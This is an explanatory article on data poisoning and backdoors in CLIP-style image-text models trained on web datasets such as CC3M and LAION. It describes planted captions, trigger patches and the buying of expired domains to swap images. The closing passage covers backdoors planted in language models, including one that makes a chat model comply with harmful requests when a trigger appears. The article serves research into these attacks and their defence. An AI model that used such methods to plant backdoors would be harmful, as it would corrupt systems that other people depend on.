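# Black-box data poisoning of web-scraped image-text datasets, and why they are hard to clean

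## CC3M and how models learn from unchecked captions

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of misleading examples into a machine-learning model's training data. Datasets of captioned web images are a natural target because anyone can publish a picture with a caption, and nobody reads the captions before training. Google released one such dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), in 2018. It holds about 3.3 million images, each paired with the text found with it, and several poisoning studies use it in their experiments.

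A data-only attacker can change the training data but cannot directly change the training code or the model. The poisoning is "black-box" if the attacker also doesn't know the model's internals, such as its architecture and parameters. Such an attacker plants a few image-caption pairs and waits for someone to train on them. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first paper to test this on models that learn from images and text together. Three planted pairs among CC3M's three million were sometimes enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image. Such pairs are hard to find, partly because so many honest captions on the web are wrong or irrelevant that a wrong caption is only weak evidence of an attack.

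### How Google made CC3M

The captions in CC3M began as alt-text, an HTML attribute used to describe an image for people who cannot see it. Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) point out in *Conceptual Captions* that alt-text doesn't have to be a good description, and much of it consists of hashtags or keywords for search engines. The Google team started from about one billion English web pages with over five billion images and ran every candidate image-text pair through a series of automatic filters.

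The first filter used only the image. It kept JPEG files with both sides longer than 400 pixels and the longer side no more than twice the shorter, and it dropped any that triggered a detector for pornography or profanity. This stage removed more than 65 percent of candidates.

The text filter was stricter and passed only about 3 percent of captions. A caption had to start with a capital letter and contain a noun, a preposition and a determiner (such as "the"). The filter rejected captions that were repetitive, had strongly positive or negative sentiment, or contained any word that appears fewer than five times in the English Wikipedia. The software also cropped stock phrases such as "click to enlarge picture".

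A third filter was the only one that tested whether image and text belong together. An image classifier chose from about 100,000 labels and assigned five to twenty to each image. A pair passed if even one word of the caption matched a label. Around 60 percent of the candidates that reached this filter failed.

Sharma and colleagues reported that 0.2 percent of the original candidates remained. Most of their captions still contained proper names, which a model can hardly infer from pixels, so the software replaced names with general terms and deleted dates and places. A caption about Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart at a film premiere in Deauville became "actors attend the premiere at festival". This step removed about 20 percent of pairs because the rewriting left their captions too short or inconsistent. A last filter kept the roughly 55 percent of pairs in which every recognised concept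 occurred more than 100 times in the collection. The final training split had 3,318,333 pairs. Sharma and Soricut (2018) gave the overall rejection rate as 99.94 percent in *Conceptual Captions*, Google's announcement of the dataset.

People entered the process only at the end, when three professional raters used common sense to mark each of 4,000 sampled pairs good or bad. Of the captions, 96.9 percent won approval from at least one rater, 90.3 percent from at least two, and 78.5 percent from all three. The sample came from the test split, the portion reserved for measuring models. Sharma and colleagues used human judgements to clean that split but left the training split as the pipeline produced it. If the training split resembles the sample, a majority of raters would reject some 320,000 of its captions, many of them presumably in mismatched pairs, where the text does not describe the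 image.

The filters are strict about grammar, vocabulary, decency and a minimal fit between words and picture. They don't check who wrote a caption or why, so a fluent false caption passes as easily as an accurate one. Carlini and Terzis say that automated cleaning in general was designed to remove obvious noise, not to provide security. Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* presents the absence of human annotators as a strength because it lets the process scale.

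Google's download page, *Conceptual Captions*, provides CC3M as two-column text files of captions and image web addresses, without the images. Anyone training on CC3M has to download the images from the original sites, where links may have died or domains changed owners since 2018.

### Why builders accept noisy labels

Supervision is the part of the training data that specifies the right answer. For the usual training set of ImageNet, the standard hand-labelled dataset, people sorted 1.28 million images into 1,000 categories. A weakly supervised dataset instead uses labels that were produced for another purpose, in this case the text that web pages attach to their images. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes such text as "a weak and noisy form of supervision". Terms vary. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced OpenAI's model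 CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, found earlier authors describing nearly the same method as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

The most obvious reason to accept the noise is that it saves money. Carlini and Terzis cite an estimate of several million dollars for labelling ImageNet, while the only costs of using alt-text are crawling and filtering.

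Captions also cover far more of the world than a fixed list of categories can. In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) loosened CC3M's image and text filters and obtained 12.4 million pairs, a dataset known as CC12M. The word "mangosteen" is absent from CC3M but occurs 212 times in CC12M, and "jellyfish" went from 456 occurrences to 2,901. The captions were less accurate, however. Two annotators judged 76.6 percent of 100 sampled captions a good fit, against the 90.3 percent reported for CC3M under a somewhat different rating scheme. Models still did better after training on the larger, noisier set, although the comparison cannot separate the benefit of size from the harm of noise.

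Classifiers that learn from ImageNet alone tend to pick up quirks of that dataset and lose accuracy on new test images of the same categories. CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the web, was much more robust on such tests. It also reached 76.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet itself without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images, matching ResNet-50, a well-known classifier trained on all of them.

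Dataset builders therefore tolerate bad captions on purpose. A defender who deletes every doubtful pair would lose some of the breadth that made web data attractive.

### CC3M beside the datasets of 2026

CC3M is tiny by present standards. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), which evaluates 194 public models, describes even CC12M as comparatively modest. The research model in *Sparse CLIP* (2026) draws on MetaCLIP, a set of billions of pairs from the public web archive Common Crawl. The company Mistral trained the model in *Clipstral* (2026) on an even larger pool. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) compares the main methods of building such collections, including the open LAION and DataComp pipelines. None of these methods uses manual labelling.

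| Dataset | Image-text pairs | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.3 million | Sharma and colleagues |
| CC12M | 12.4 million | Changpinyo and colleagues |
| OpenAI's set for the first CLIP | 400 million | Radford and colleagues |
| MetaCLIP | about 2.2 billion | *Sparse CLIP* |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | Gupta and Passerone |
| Mistral's pool for Clipstral | about 7.6 billion | *Clipstral* |
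| WebLI, behind Google's SigLIP models | 10 billion, in 109 languages | *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* |
| DataComp, before filtering | 12.8 billion | Gupta and Passerone |

Researchers still use CC3M for experiments that require training many models from scratch. For *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained 30 architectures on CC3M and the same 30 on CC12M. Poisoning research also requires many models, because measuring an attack properly means repeating it. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for each backdoor setting they tried, using roughly 10,000 GPU hours. By comparison, a single run of Clipstral's first training stage took about 75,000 hours on much newer chips. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained on two GPUs for *CleanCLIP*, a study of how to remove backdoors from a trained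 model, and say they chose CC3M because it suited their storage and computing power.

CC3M is convenient, but results measured on it may not carry over unchanged to a dataset two thousand times its size. The CC3M models of Bansal and colleagues classify only about 19 percent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.2 percent for CLIP. Char and colleagues found that their largest image network overfits on CC3M, meaning it memorises training pairs at the expense of general patterns. Carlini and Terzis attribute the success of their attack in part to overfitting, whereas Radford and colleagues considered overfitting a minor concern with 400 million pairs.

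### The contrastive loss

CLIP and its successors consist of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in the models of Char and colleagues, 1,024 in Clipstral). Radford and colleagues first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption and found this too slow. They switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption. This method, called contrastive training, pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes those of mismatched ones apart.

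For a batch of $N$ pairs, the quantity that training tries to make small is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $u_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th image and $v_i$ the embedding of its text, both scaled to length 1. The product $u_i\cdot v_j$ is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The index $j$ runs over all members of the batch. The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct text for image $i$, out of all $N$ texts, and the second is the probability of the correct image for text $i$. The logarithm is zero when the probability is 1 and very negative when it is near 0, so the minus sign makes the loss large when the model gives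 the correct match a low probability. Dividing by $2N$ averages these losses.

The remaining symbol, $\tau$ (tau), is the temperature, which sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. The model learns it during training. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and kept it at or above 0.01.

In a batch of two pairs with $\tau$ at 0.07, an image might have a similarity of 0.3 with its own text and 0.1 with the other text. The first fraction is then about 0.95, and the penalty (its negative logarithm) is 0.06. Swapping the two similarities lowers the fraction to 0.05 and raises the penalty to 2.9. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce this penalty. Real batches are much larger. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs at a time, and Clipstral used about 150,000 with the same loss.

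A text counts as correct here only because it came with the image, and no term in the formula measures whether it is true. If a photograph of a dog has the caption "a banana", training adjusts the encoders to bring the two embeddings closer, as it would for an accurate caption.

### Zero-shot classification

Once trained, the model can sort images into categories it never had as labels, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each category, and the model picks the text whose embedding is closest to the image's. Radford and colleagues found that a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" works better than the word alone, partly because single words are ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has two categories named "crane", one for the construction machine and one for the bird.

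The code repository for OpenAI's *CLIP* includes an example with an image of a diagram and three candidate labels, "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". The model computes the cosine similarity of the image with each label and multiplies it by 100. It then converts the three scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as in the loss, which gives 99.3 percent for the diagram, 0.4 for the dog and 0.3 for the cat.

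Those figures imply that the similarity for "a diagram" exceeds that for "a dog" by only about 0.055. A small difference in an embedding's position can therefore produce a near-certain answer, and an attacker who can move an image's embedding a modest distance can change that answer. The consequences may also extend beyond classification, since Char and colleagues list image generators, video systems and conversational models among those that inherit CLIP's encoders or use its embeddings.

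### The basic terms of poisoning

A planted pair, also called a poisoned pair, is an image-text pair that an attacker has added or altered so that a model trained on it misbehaves. Attackers have two main goals.

Targeted poisoning tries to make the model misread one particular image. For example, an attacker who wants the model to label a certain photograph of a cat "basketball" plants copies of that photograph with captions about basketball. Other cat pictures are unaffected. The planted captions all pull the photograph's embedding in the same direction, unlike accidental caption errors, which tend to pull an image's embedding in many directions.

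A backdoor is a more general rule under which any input containing a certain pattern, called the trigger, gets the output the attacker chose. Carlini and Terzis used a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard patch laid over the image. Bansal and colleagues chose "banana" as the output, so the model labeled a photograph of a ship as a banana when the trigger was present and as a ship when it was not.

The poisoning rate is the share of a dataset's pairs that are planted. In a dataset of three million pairs, three planted pairs make a rate of 0.0001 percent, and 300 make a rate of 0.01 percent.

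The attack success rate measures how often the attacker gets the chosen output, but its calculation depends on the attack. For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and calculated the share that misclassified the chosen image, so 8 failures out of 32 would be a rate of 25 percent. For a backdoor, Bansal and colleagues calculated the share of images on which the attack worked against a single model. If adding the trigger to 1,000 pictures of other things makes the model label 990 of them as bananas, the rate is 99 percent. The two rates can't be compared directly, because the first estimates the attacker's odds before training and the second measures how reliably an existing backdoor works.

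In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, neither attack significantly lowered any model's zero-shot accuracy on normal test images, so a developer who runs only the usual benchmarks would see nothing wrong.

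## What an attacker who only plants data can do

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, can do and knows. A short formula captures the position of the data-only attacker. Carlini and Terzis write the clean dataset as $X$, the planted pairs as $P$ and the training algorithm as $T$. If $F$ stands for the filters that someone applies before training, the resulting model $f$ is

$$f = T(F(X \cup P))$$

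The attacker chooses $P$, while the victim chooses $F$ and $T$, where $T$ covers the architecture, the loss and the number of passes over the data. Some attackers overwrite existing pairs instead of adding new ones, which also removes pairs from $X$, but they still don't control $F$ or $T$.

Attackers who fit this definition vary widely in strength, depending on which half of an image-text pair they can change, what they know, whether the planted pairs are certain to reach the training set, and which decisions the victim makes alone.

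### Four published threat models

Carlini and Terzis assume an attacker who can add only a few image-text pairs but can choose both the image and the caption. Earlier attacks on labelled datasets needed to poison so much of the data that, at the same rate, an attacker would have to alter a million images in CLIP's training set. Carlini and Terzis considered that unrealistic and studied attackers who plant 100 to 10,000 times fewer.

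They did not examine how even those few pairs would get into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) later did, describing an attacker who can change the images at some of the web addresses on a dataset's published list, for example after a domain has expired. The attacker cannot edit the captions, which are part of the list, or add or remove entries.

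In *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the attacker changes only the text. They write new captions for unaltered public images and post the pairs online in the hope that a crawler collects them.

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) covers both an attacker who trains and releases a model and one who only plants data. The data-only attacker adds a small trigger that resembles a QR code to the image, and adds a phrase about the target to the caption while keeping its original words.

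| Threat model | What the attacker can change | What the attacker knows | Are the pairs certain to get in? | What the victim alone decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | Image and text of a few added pairs | The dataset's captions and, in one variant, the label texts for zero-shot classification | Assumed | Training and all later use |
| Carlini and colleagues | Images at some listed addresses | The published list of addresses and captions | Yes, if the victim downloads while the attacker controls the address | When to download, whether to verify the files, training |
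| Yao and colleagues | Text only | Public images and captions, but nothing about the model | No | Collection, filtering, training |
| Liang and colleagues, data-only path | Image and text | The dataset and a public pretrained model | Assumed | Training |

An attacker who controls only the images has to find suitable captions instead of writing them. Carlini and Terzis chose their captions freely, so the success rates they measured apply to this attacker only if enough captions about the target are paired with image URLs the attacker can control.

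Yao and colleagues argue that a trigger survives better in text than in an image, because compression or cropping can ruin a pattern in the pixels, while a caption is usually copied unchanged. CC3M is a partial counterexample, since Google's processing would have removed a proper name used as a trigger and blocked most invented trigger words. Unlike a patch on an image, a text trigger affects searches. A query containing the trigger brings up images of the attacker's chosen class, whatever else is in the query.

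Only Yao and colleagues state that the attacker cannot be sure the planted pairs will get into the dataset. Their experiments do not measure how much harder this makes the attack, because they put all the planted pairs straight into the training set. The success rates reported by Carlini and Terzis and by Liang and colleagues are also for attackers whose pairs have all reached the dataset. Filtering could make the attack much harder. At CC3M's rejection rate of 99.94 percent, an attacker whose pairs did no better than average would have had to publish about 1,700 for each one that got in. Someone who had read Google's description of the filters could presumably have managed with far fewer.

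### What the victim decides

An attacker who plants a pair in the training set cannot choose what the model learns from it. Training can bring the embeddings of the image and caption together by moving either one. Carlini and Terzis want the image to move, so that the model places a chosen photograph among, say, pictures of basketball. If the caption moves instead, the loss falls just as much, but the photograph may keep its old classification. They therefore pair the same photograph with many different captions, which makes it easier for training to move the one image than to move every caption. This problem does not arise when poisoning an ordinary classifier, because its labels are fixed categories.

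The victim also chooses how many passes to make over the training data, and each pass repeats every planted pair. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 passes, and Yao and colleagues for 10. Stopping early would probably not protect the victim, since Yao and colleagues' targeted poisoning worked about half the time after two passes.

In Carlini and Terzis's attack, the attacker has no influence after training. If someone uses the model's embeddings to train a new classifier, the attacker sees neither the new data nor the new algorithm. Zero-shot classification is easier to anticipate because CLIP has a standard set of 80 sentence templates for labels. Carlini and Terzis tried planting captions built from these templates, and captions they found by searching the dataset for the target word. The search returned some misleading captions, such as one about a basketball hoop on a rural house, but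 the attack still worked because most of the captions fit the target. For backdoors, they used only captions from the dataset so that the attacker would not need to know the templates.

### Two meanings of "black-box"

Liang and colleagues call their data-only path black-box because the attacker controls only the dataset and has no access to the model. Yao and colleagues use "strict black-box" for an attacker who also knows nothing about the model's architecture, training procedure or parameters.

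The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines "black-box" solely by what the attacker knows in the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (March 2025). A black-box attacker has little or no information about the system, a white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run), and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Liang and colleagues instead use "white-box" for an attacker who controls the training.

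An attacker can be black-box in one sense but not the other. An employee who can read all the training code but change none of it has white-box knowledge in NIST's sense, yet could attack only by planting data. Someone who slips malicious code into a public training library is not a data-only attacker, but may know nothing about the models that people will train with it.

NIST also allows a black-box attacker to query the model, which means sending it inputs and looking at the outputs. An attacker who plants image-text pairs on the web often cannot do even that, because the victim's model does not exist yet.

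### Public models as stand-ins

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can instead download a public one, design the planted pairs on it and rely on them to affect other models in a similar way. NIST calls this transferability and describes it as the most popular method for grey-box poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance.

Yao and colleagues used a public version of CLIP to select and write their captions. The victim's image encoder had a different architecture, so the attacker really was working without knowledge of the victim's model. The attacker did have some knowledge of the training data, because Yao and colleagues trained their caption generator on CC3M and CC12M, and one of their two victim models learned from a million CC3M pairs. A real attacker could do the same, since both datasets are public.

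The attack by Liang and colleagues relies more heavily on the stand-in. The attacker freezes the parameters of a public CLIP model and adjusts the trigger until images that carry it have similar embeddings, close to those of the target class. In the main experiments, the victim then starts from the same CLIP model and trains it further on 500,000 CC3M pairs, so the attacker knows the victim's exact starting point. That is plausible, since many developers build on public models, but under NIST's definition the attack is grey-box at best.

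The attacker also uses the stand-in to pick which 1,500 of the 500,000 pairs to alter. Reading all of CC3M's captions is easy, but the attacker in Carlini and colleagues' work controls only certain web addresses, and so cannot choose freely which pairs to alter. An outsider could at most publish altered copies and hope that they get into the dataset.

Liang and colleagues' standard settings also include two extra terms in the loss, which only someone who controls training could add. Their best-known figures therefore seem to reflect both planted data and control over training. A cross-model test comes closer to the data-only case. They removed the extra terms and used pairs designed on one CLIP model to attack four other models, and the attack still succeeded 77 to 99 percent of the time. This is good evidence that a stand-in model can work across architectures, though the attacker in this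 test could still choose among all the pairs.

### The attacker in NIST's taxonomy

NIST sorts attacks on predictive systems, such as image classifiers, by six attacker capabilities. Four are control of the training data, test data, model and source code, and a fifth is query access. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that prevents the attacker from setting the labels of the planted examples. An attacker who only plants data controls some training data but neither the model nor the source code. NIST accordingly separates data poisoning from model poisoning.

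Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, based on who runs the training. In data poisoning, the defender has full control of it. In what they call training manipulation, the attacker can change the loss as well as the data, and then releases the model for others to download.

In NIST's list, a backdoor attack requires control of test data as well as training data. The planted pairs train the model to respond to a trigger, but someone still has to give it an input containing that trigger. An attacker who will never influence the model's inputs therefore has little use for a backdoor unless the trigger occurs naturally. At test time, targeted poisoning requires only that the model process the chosen image.

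The label limit is harder to apply to captions. NIST calls poisoning "clean-label" when the attacker does not control the labels. Huang and colleagues apply the term to CLIP when an attacker adds a trigger to images whose captions already name the target and leaves the captions unchanged. Each caption still describes its image, so the pair is clean-label in the usual sense for image-text data. The image-only attacker of Carlini and colleagues does not control captions either, but can still create a mismatched pair by replacing a picture of a dog with one of a car. Although neither attacker changes the captions, a filter that compares text and image might flag the car and miss the trigger.

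### Hard cases

Someone who publishes an entire poisoned dataset chooses all the pairs and does the first round of filtering. This attacker still controls only the data, since the victim can filter again and decides how to train. Carlini and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that dataset maintainers are honest, while Liang and colleagues include it by allowing full control of the training data. The attacker can be sure that the planted pairs are included, and there is no practical limit on their number. But if the dataset is a list of links, like CC3M, a dishonest publisher controls only the captions and the choice of links, unless the publisher also hosts the images.

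Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset for a particular task. Planting pairs in that dataset is also a data-only attack, and Yao and colleagues list earlier examples. Carlini and Terzis studied a different case, in which the attacker has no access to fine-tuning data. Poisoning rates are also harder to compare, because a fine-tuned model has already learned from other data. The 1,500 planted pairs of Liang and colleagues make up 0.3 percent of the 500,000 pairs in the second round of training, but less than 0.0004 percent of all the pairs the model has learned from, including the 400 million in CLIP's original training. In this respect, their experiment is closer to fine-tuning than to training from scratch on a web-scale dataset.

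An artist who alters the pictures on her own website so that models trained on them misread her work is a data-only attacker, even though she owns the pictures and may regard the change as self-defence. She changes the images, and perhaps their captions, without knowing whether anyone will collect them. NIST defines attacks of this type as deliberate interference that makes a system perform contrary to its intended objectives, and this definition does not depend on who owns the data. She would not be an attacker if she stamped a logo on all her pictures of horses simply to mark them as hers. A model might learn to associate the logo with horses, but the interference would not be deliberate.

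The logo would then work like a backdoor by accident, as did the unintentional backdoor that Huang and colleagues found in CC3M. The pairs behind such a backdoor don't count as planted, because nobody added them to make a model misbehave. NIST's taxonomy likewise excludes flaws that arise without an adversary. A developer would still want to remove accidental backdoors, since anyone who discovers the trigger can use it without having planted anything.

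## How many planted pairs it takes

Three planted pairs among three million can change how a model classifies one photograph, yet models learn well from datasets in which hundreds of thousands of captions may be wrong. Carlini and colleagues note that neural networks in general tolerate many random label errors, but a tiny number of deliberate ones is enough to cause targeted mistakes. Much of this difference comes from the contrastive loss.

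### The pull of a single pair

Let $s_{ij}=u_i\cdot v_j$ be the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the image's own caption. The loss for that image is

$$\ell_i=-\log p=-\frac{s_{ii}}{\tau}+\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}$$

Differentiating with respect to the similarity between the image and its own caption gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{ii}}=-\frac{1}{\tau}+\frac{p}{\tau}=-\frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

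The minus sign means the loss falls as the similarity rises, so training pulls the image and its caption together with strength $(1-p)/\tau$. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) derives the same expression and adds that the other captions in the batch push the image away with the same total strength. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the result as a vector pointing towards the image's own caption and away from a weighted average of the others. The other half of CLIP's loss does the same for each caption.

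An untrained model gives every caption in a batch of 1,024 pairs roughly the same probability, so $p$ is about 1/1,024. At a temperature of 0.07, the pull is 0.999/0.07, or about 14.3. Once the model gives the correct caption a probability of 0.9, the pull drops to 0.1/0.07, or about 1.4. The pull from an unlearned pair is therefore about ten times that from a well-learned one at any temperature.

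Mismatched pairs gain influence in this way as training goes on. Ordinary pairs resemble thousands of others, so the model learns them together and their pull fades. A photograph of a cat with a caption about basketball resembles few other pairs, so its pull stays near the maximum of $1/\tau$. That maximum is the same for every pair, so a planted pair cannot pull harder than an accidental error to which the model gives the same probability.

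### Why accidental errors cancel out

Planted pairs pull the model in the same direction, whereas accidental errors pull it in random directions and mostly cancel out. A hundred equal pulls add up to 100 times a single pull if they share a direction, but typically to only about 10 times (the square root of 100) if their directions are random.

If 200 of 1,000 dog photographs have wrong captions, each error slightly changes how the model represents the other dog photographs, because the same encoder processes them all. One error pulls these representations towards bananas and another towards bridges, but the 800 correct captions all pull them towards dogs, so the model still learns what a dog looks like.

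*Captured by Captions* (2025), a study of memorisation in CLIP models, found that the models memorise mis-captioned and atypical pairs more than any others. An accidental captioning error may therefore still cause a model to misread that one photograph, but nobody chose the photograph or the mistake.

Accidental errors do not cancel out when they all reinforce the same association. The unintentional backdoor that Huang and colleagues found in CC3M came from 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. The trigger they reconstructed from a model trained on the dataset worked on 92 percent of ImageNet test images. Triggers they made the same way for "great white shark" worked on only 45 percent of images in one attempt and 13 percent in another. The repetition in the data therefore seems to account for much of the cake trigger's strength.

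An attacker creates this agreement on purpose. Carlini and Terzis also took their target photographs from CC3M's validation split, which is not used for training, so the training data had no clean pairs with the same photographs to counteract the planted ones.

### Which encoder moves

Using varied captions, as Carlini and Terzis did, tends to move the image more than the captions. If a photograph has 30 planted captions about basketball, each pass over the data pulls the photograph towards basketball 30 times but pulls each caption towards the photograph only once. When the attacker copies the captions from the dataset, those captions also still appear there with their original images, which helps to hold them in place.

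Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, tested how much each encoder contributes. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on data that paired texts about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes, then searched a set of test images using texts about sheep. The image embeddings shifted more than the text embeddings, relative to a model fine-tuned on clean data.

They then repeated the attack with one or both encoders frozen. The highest-ranked aeroplane was at position 2.2 on average when both encoders could change, 3.0 when only the image encoder could, 3.5 when only the text encoder could, and 48 when neither could. Changing either encoder alone is therefore enough to produce most of the attack's effect.

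*Captured by Captions*, by contrast, found the text encoder more responsible for memorisation. The findings are compatible because an ordinary mis-captioned pair has one image and one caption, so it lacks the many-to-one arrangement that favours moving the image embedding. Carlini and Terzis also confirmed that an attacker can target the text encoder, and they point out that an attacker who doesn't care which embedding moves avoids the difficulty.

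### The first measurements

For their main experiments, Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch with a ResNet-50 image encoder, a batch size of 1,024 and 30 passes over the data. They used CC3M and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. For each targeted attack, they picked a random photograph and a random ImageNet category, and planted between 1 and 512 pairs.

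With three planted pairs in CC3M, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for a random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The comparable attack on semi-supervised learning, which trains on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images, needs to poison about 0.1 percent of the data, or 1,000 times the share that three pairs make up in CC3M.

Fifteen planted pairs in the 15-million-pair set succeeded 20 percent of the time. These percentages are rough because each comes from 32 models. A result of 40 percent from 32 independent trials is compatible with a true rate from about 25 to 58 percent.

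The targeted attack also worked against a new classifier trained on the poisoned model's embeddings of 50,000 ImageNet images, and it succeeded in the same cases as in zero-shot classification. But some backdoors that worked in zero-shot classification failed in the new classifier.

Backdoors needed far more planted pairs. Poisoning 0.01 percent of CC3M, or 300 pairs, gave an attack success rate of 50 percent. This is likely because the planted images have only the trigger in common. The model has to learn to follow the trigger in new images, regardless of what else they show.

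Training 32 models for every setting was too expensive, so Carlini and Terzis used 8 models and a cheaper measure for further tests. They measured how much the trigger increased the similarity between the embeddings of two unrelated images. Such images normally had a similarity of about 0.1. With a 0.01 percent poisoning rate, adding the trigger to both images raised it to 0.78, about five standard deviations above normal. They called this distance in standard deviations the backdoor z-score and varied three factors:

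- **Dataset size.** With 300 planted pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. With 75, it was just as strong up to a million pairs but weaker at two and three million.
- **Model size.** Models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. Those with 5 million sometimes did, with z-scores as low as 0.3 and as high as 5.4. At 30 million parameters every model learned it, with scores between 5.1 and 5.9.
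- **Patch size.** A trigger of 2 by 2 pixels failed, while one of 4 by 4 already worked. The standard 16-by-16 patch, about half a percent of the image's area, worked better still. Larger patches brought no significant gain.

Larger models are harder to defend because their greater capacity to learn from rare examples also helps them learn rare planted ones. But the largest model in this test was small by current standards, so the trend may not continue indefinitely.

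### Later measurements

Huang and colleagues repeated the attacks in 2025 on the 2.3 million CC3M pairs that were still available. At a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent, now about 230 pairs, the patch backdoor worked on 100 percent of test images with a ResNet-50, twice the original success rate. But they gave the attacker an advantage by writing the planted captions from the sentence templates used in zero-shot classification, whereas Carlini and Terzis had used only captions from the dataset. The two teams also used different training settings.

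The image encoder made a large difference. Huang and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the patch worked on it 99.8 percent of the time. At the same rate, a trigger that slightly warps the image worked 84 percent of the time on the ResNet but only 12 percent on the transformer. The minimum number of planted pairs measured on one architecture therefore may not hold for another.

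Targeted poisoning at 0.01 percent succeeded on both encoders. Huang and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate, but they describe choosing a single random image, so this may be one success per encoder. They also planted many more pairs than the three in the original result.

Carlini and colleagues tested their image-only attack on a much larger dataset, LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million captions and image addresses. They chose captions that were about the target and had images on expired domains that anyone could buy, then swapped those images in their own copy of the dataset. They trained one model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder for 32 passes over the data.

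Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, made the model misclassify the targeted image as the chosen ImageNet category 60 percent of the time. A second attack tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a particular image as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. An attacker can therefore succeed without writing any captions. These results don't show whether fewer images would work, because they are the only ones reported for LAION-400M and come from a single model.

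| Experiment | Attack | Pairs in training set | Planted pairs | Poisoning rate | Passes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | One image | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 30 | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis | One image | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 30 | 20% |
| Carlini and Terzis | Backdoor | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 30 | 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | Backdoor, ResNet-50 | 2.3 million | About 230 | 0.01% | 30 | 100% |
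| Huang and colleagues | Backdoor, ViT-B/16 | 2.3 million | About 2,300 | 0.1% | 30 | 99.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | One image, text only | 1 million | 35 per image | 0.0035% per image | 10 | 96% |
| Carlini and colleagues | One image, images only | 400 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 32 | 60% |

### Count or share

If an attack's success depends on the number of planted pairs rather than their share of the dataset, a larger dataset is no harder to poison, and it offers more places to plant them. Poisoning studies usually report the share, which suggests instead that an attacker must plant a thousand times as many pairs in a dataset a thousand times as large.

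The dataset-size test by Carlini and Terzis suggests that the number of planted pairs matters more than their share of the dataset. The same 300 pairs worked about equally well as their share fell from 0.6 to 0.01 percent. This is probably because of how the loss works. Additional honest pairs about other subjects dilute the planted ones, but they pull the model in many directions, and few pull a particular photograph or trigger away from the attacker's target.

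The largest test of how many planted examples an attack needs used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text mostly grew in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

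The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but 100 were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text to separate the effects of data and model size, and the backdoor was similarly effective.

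The number of planted examples also mattered most in two other experiments. In the first, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 percent gave similar success once the model had trained on the same number of planted examples. In the second, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

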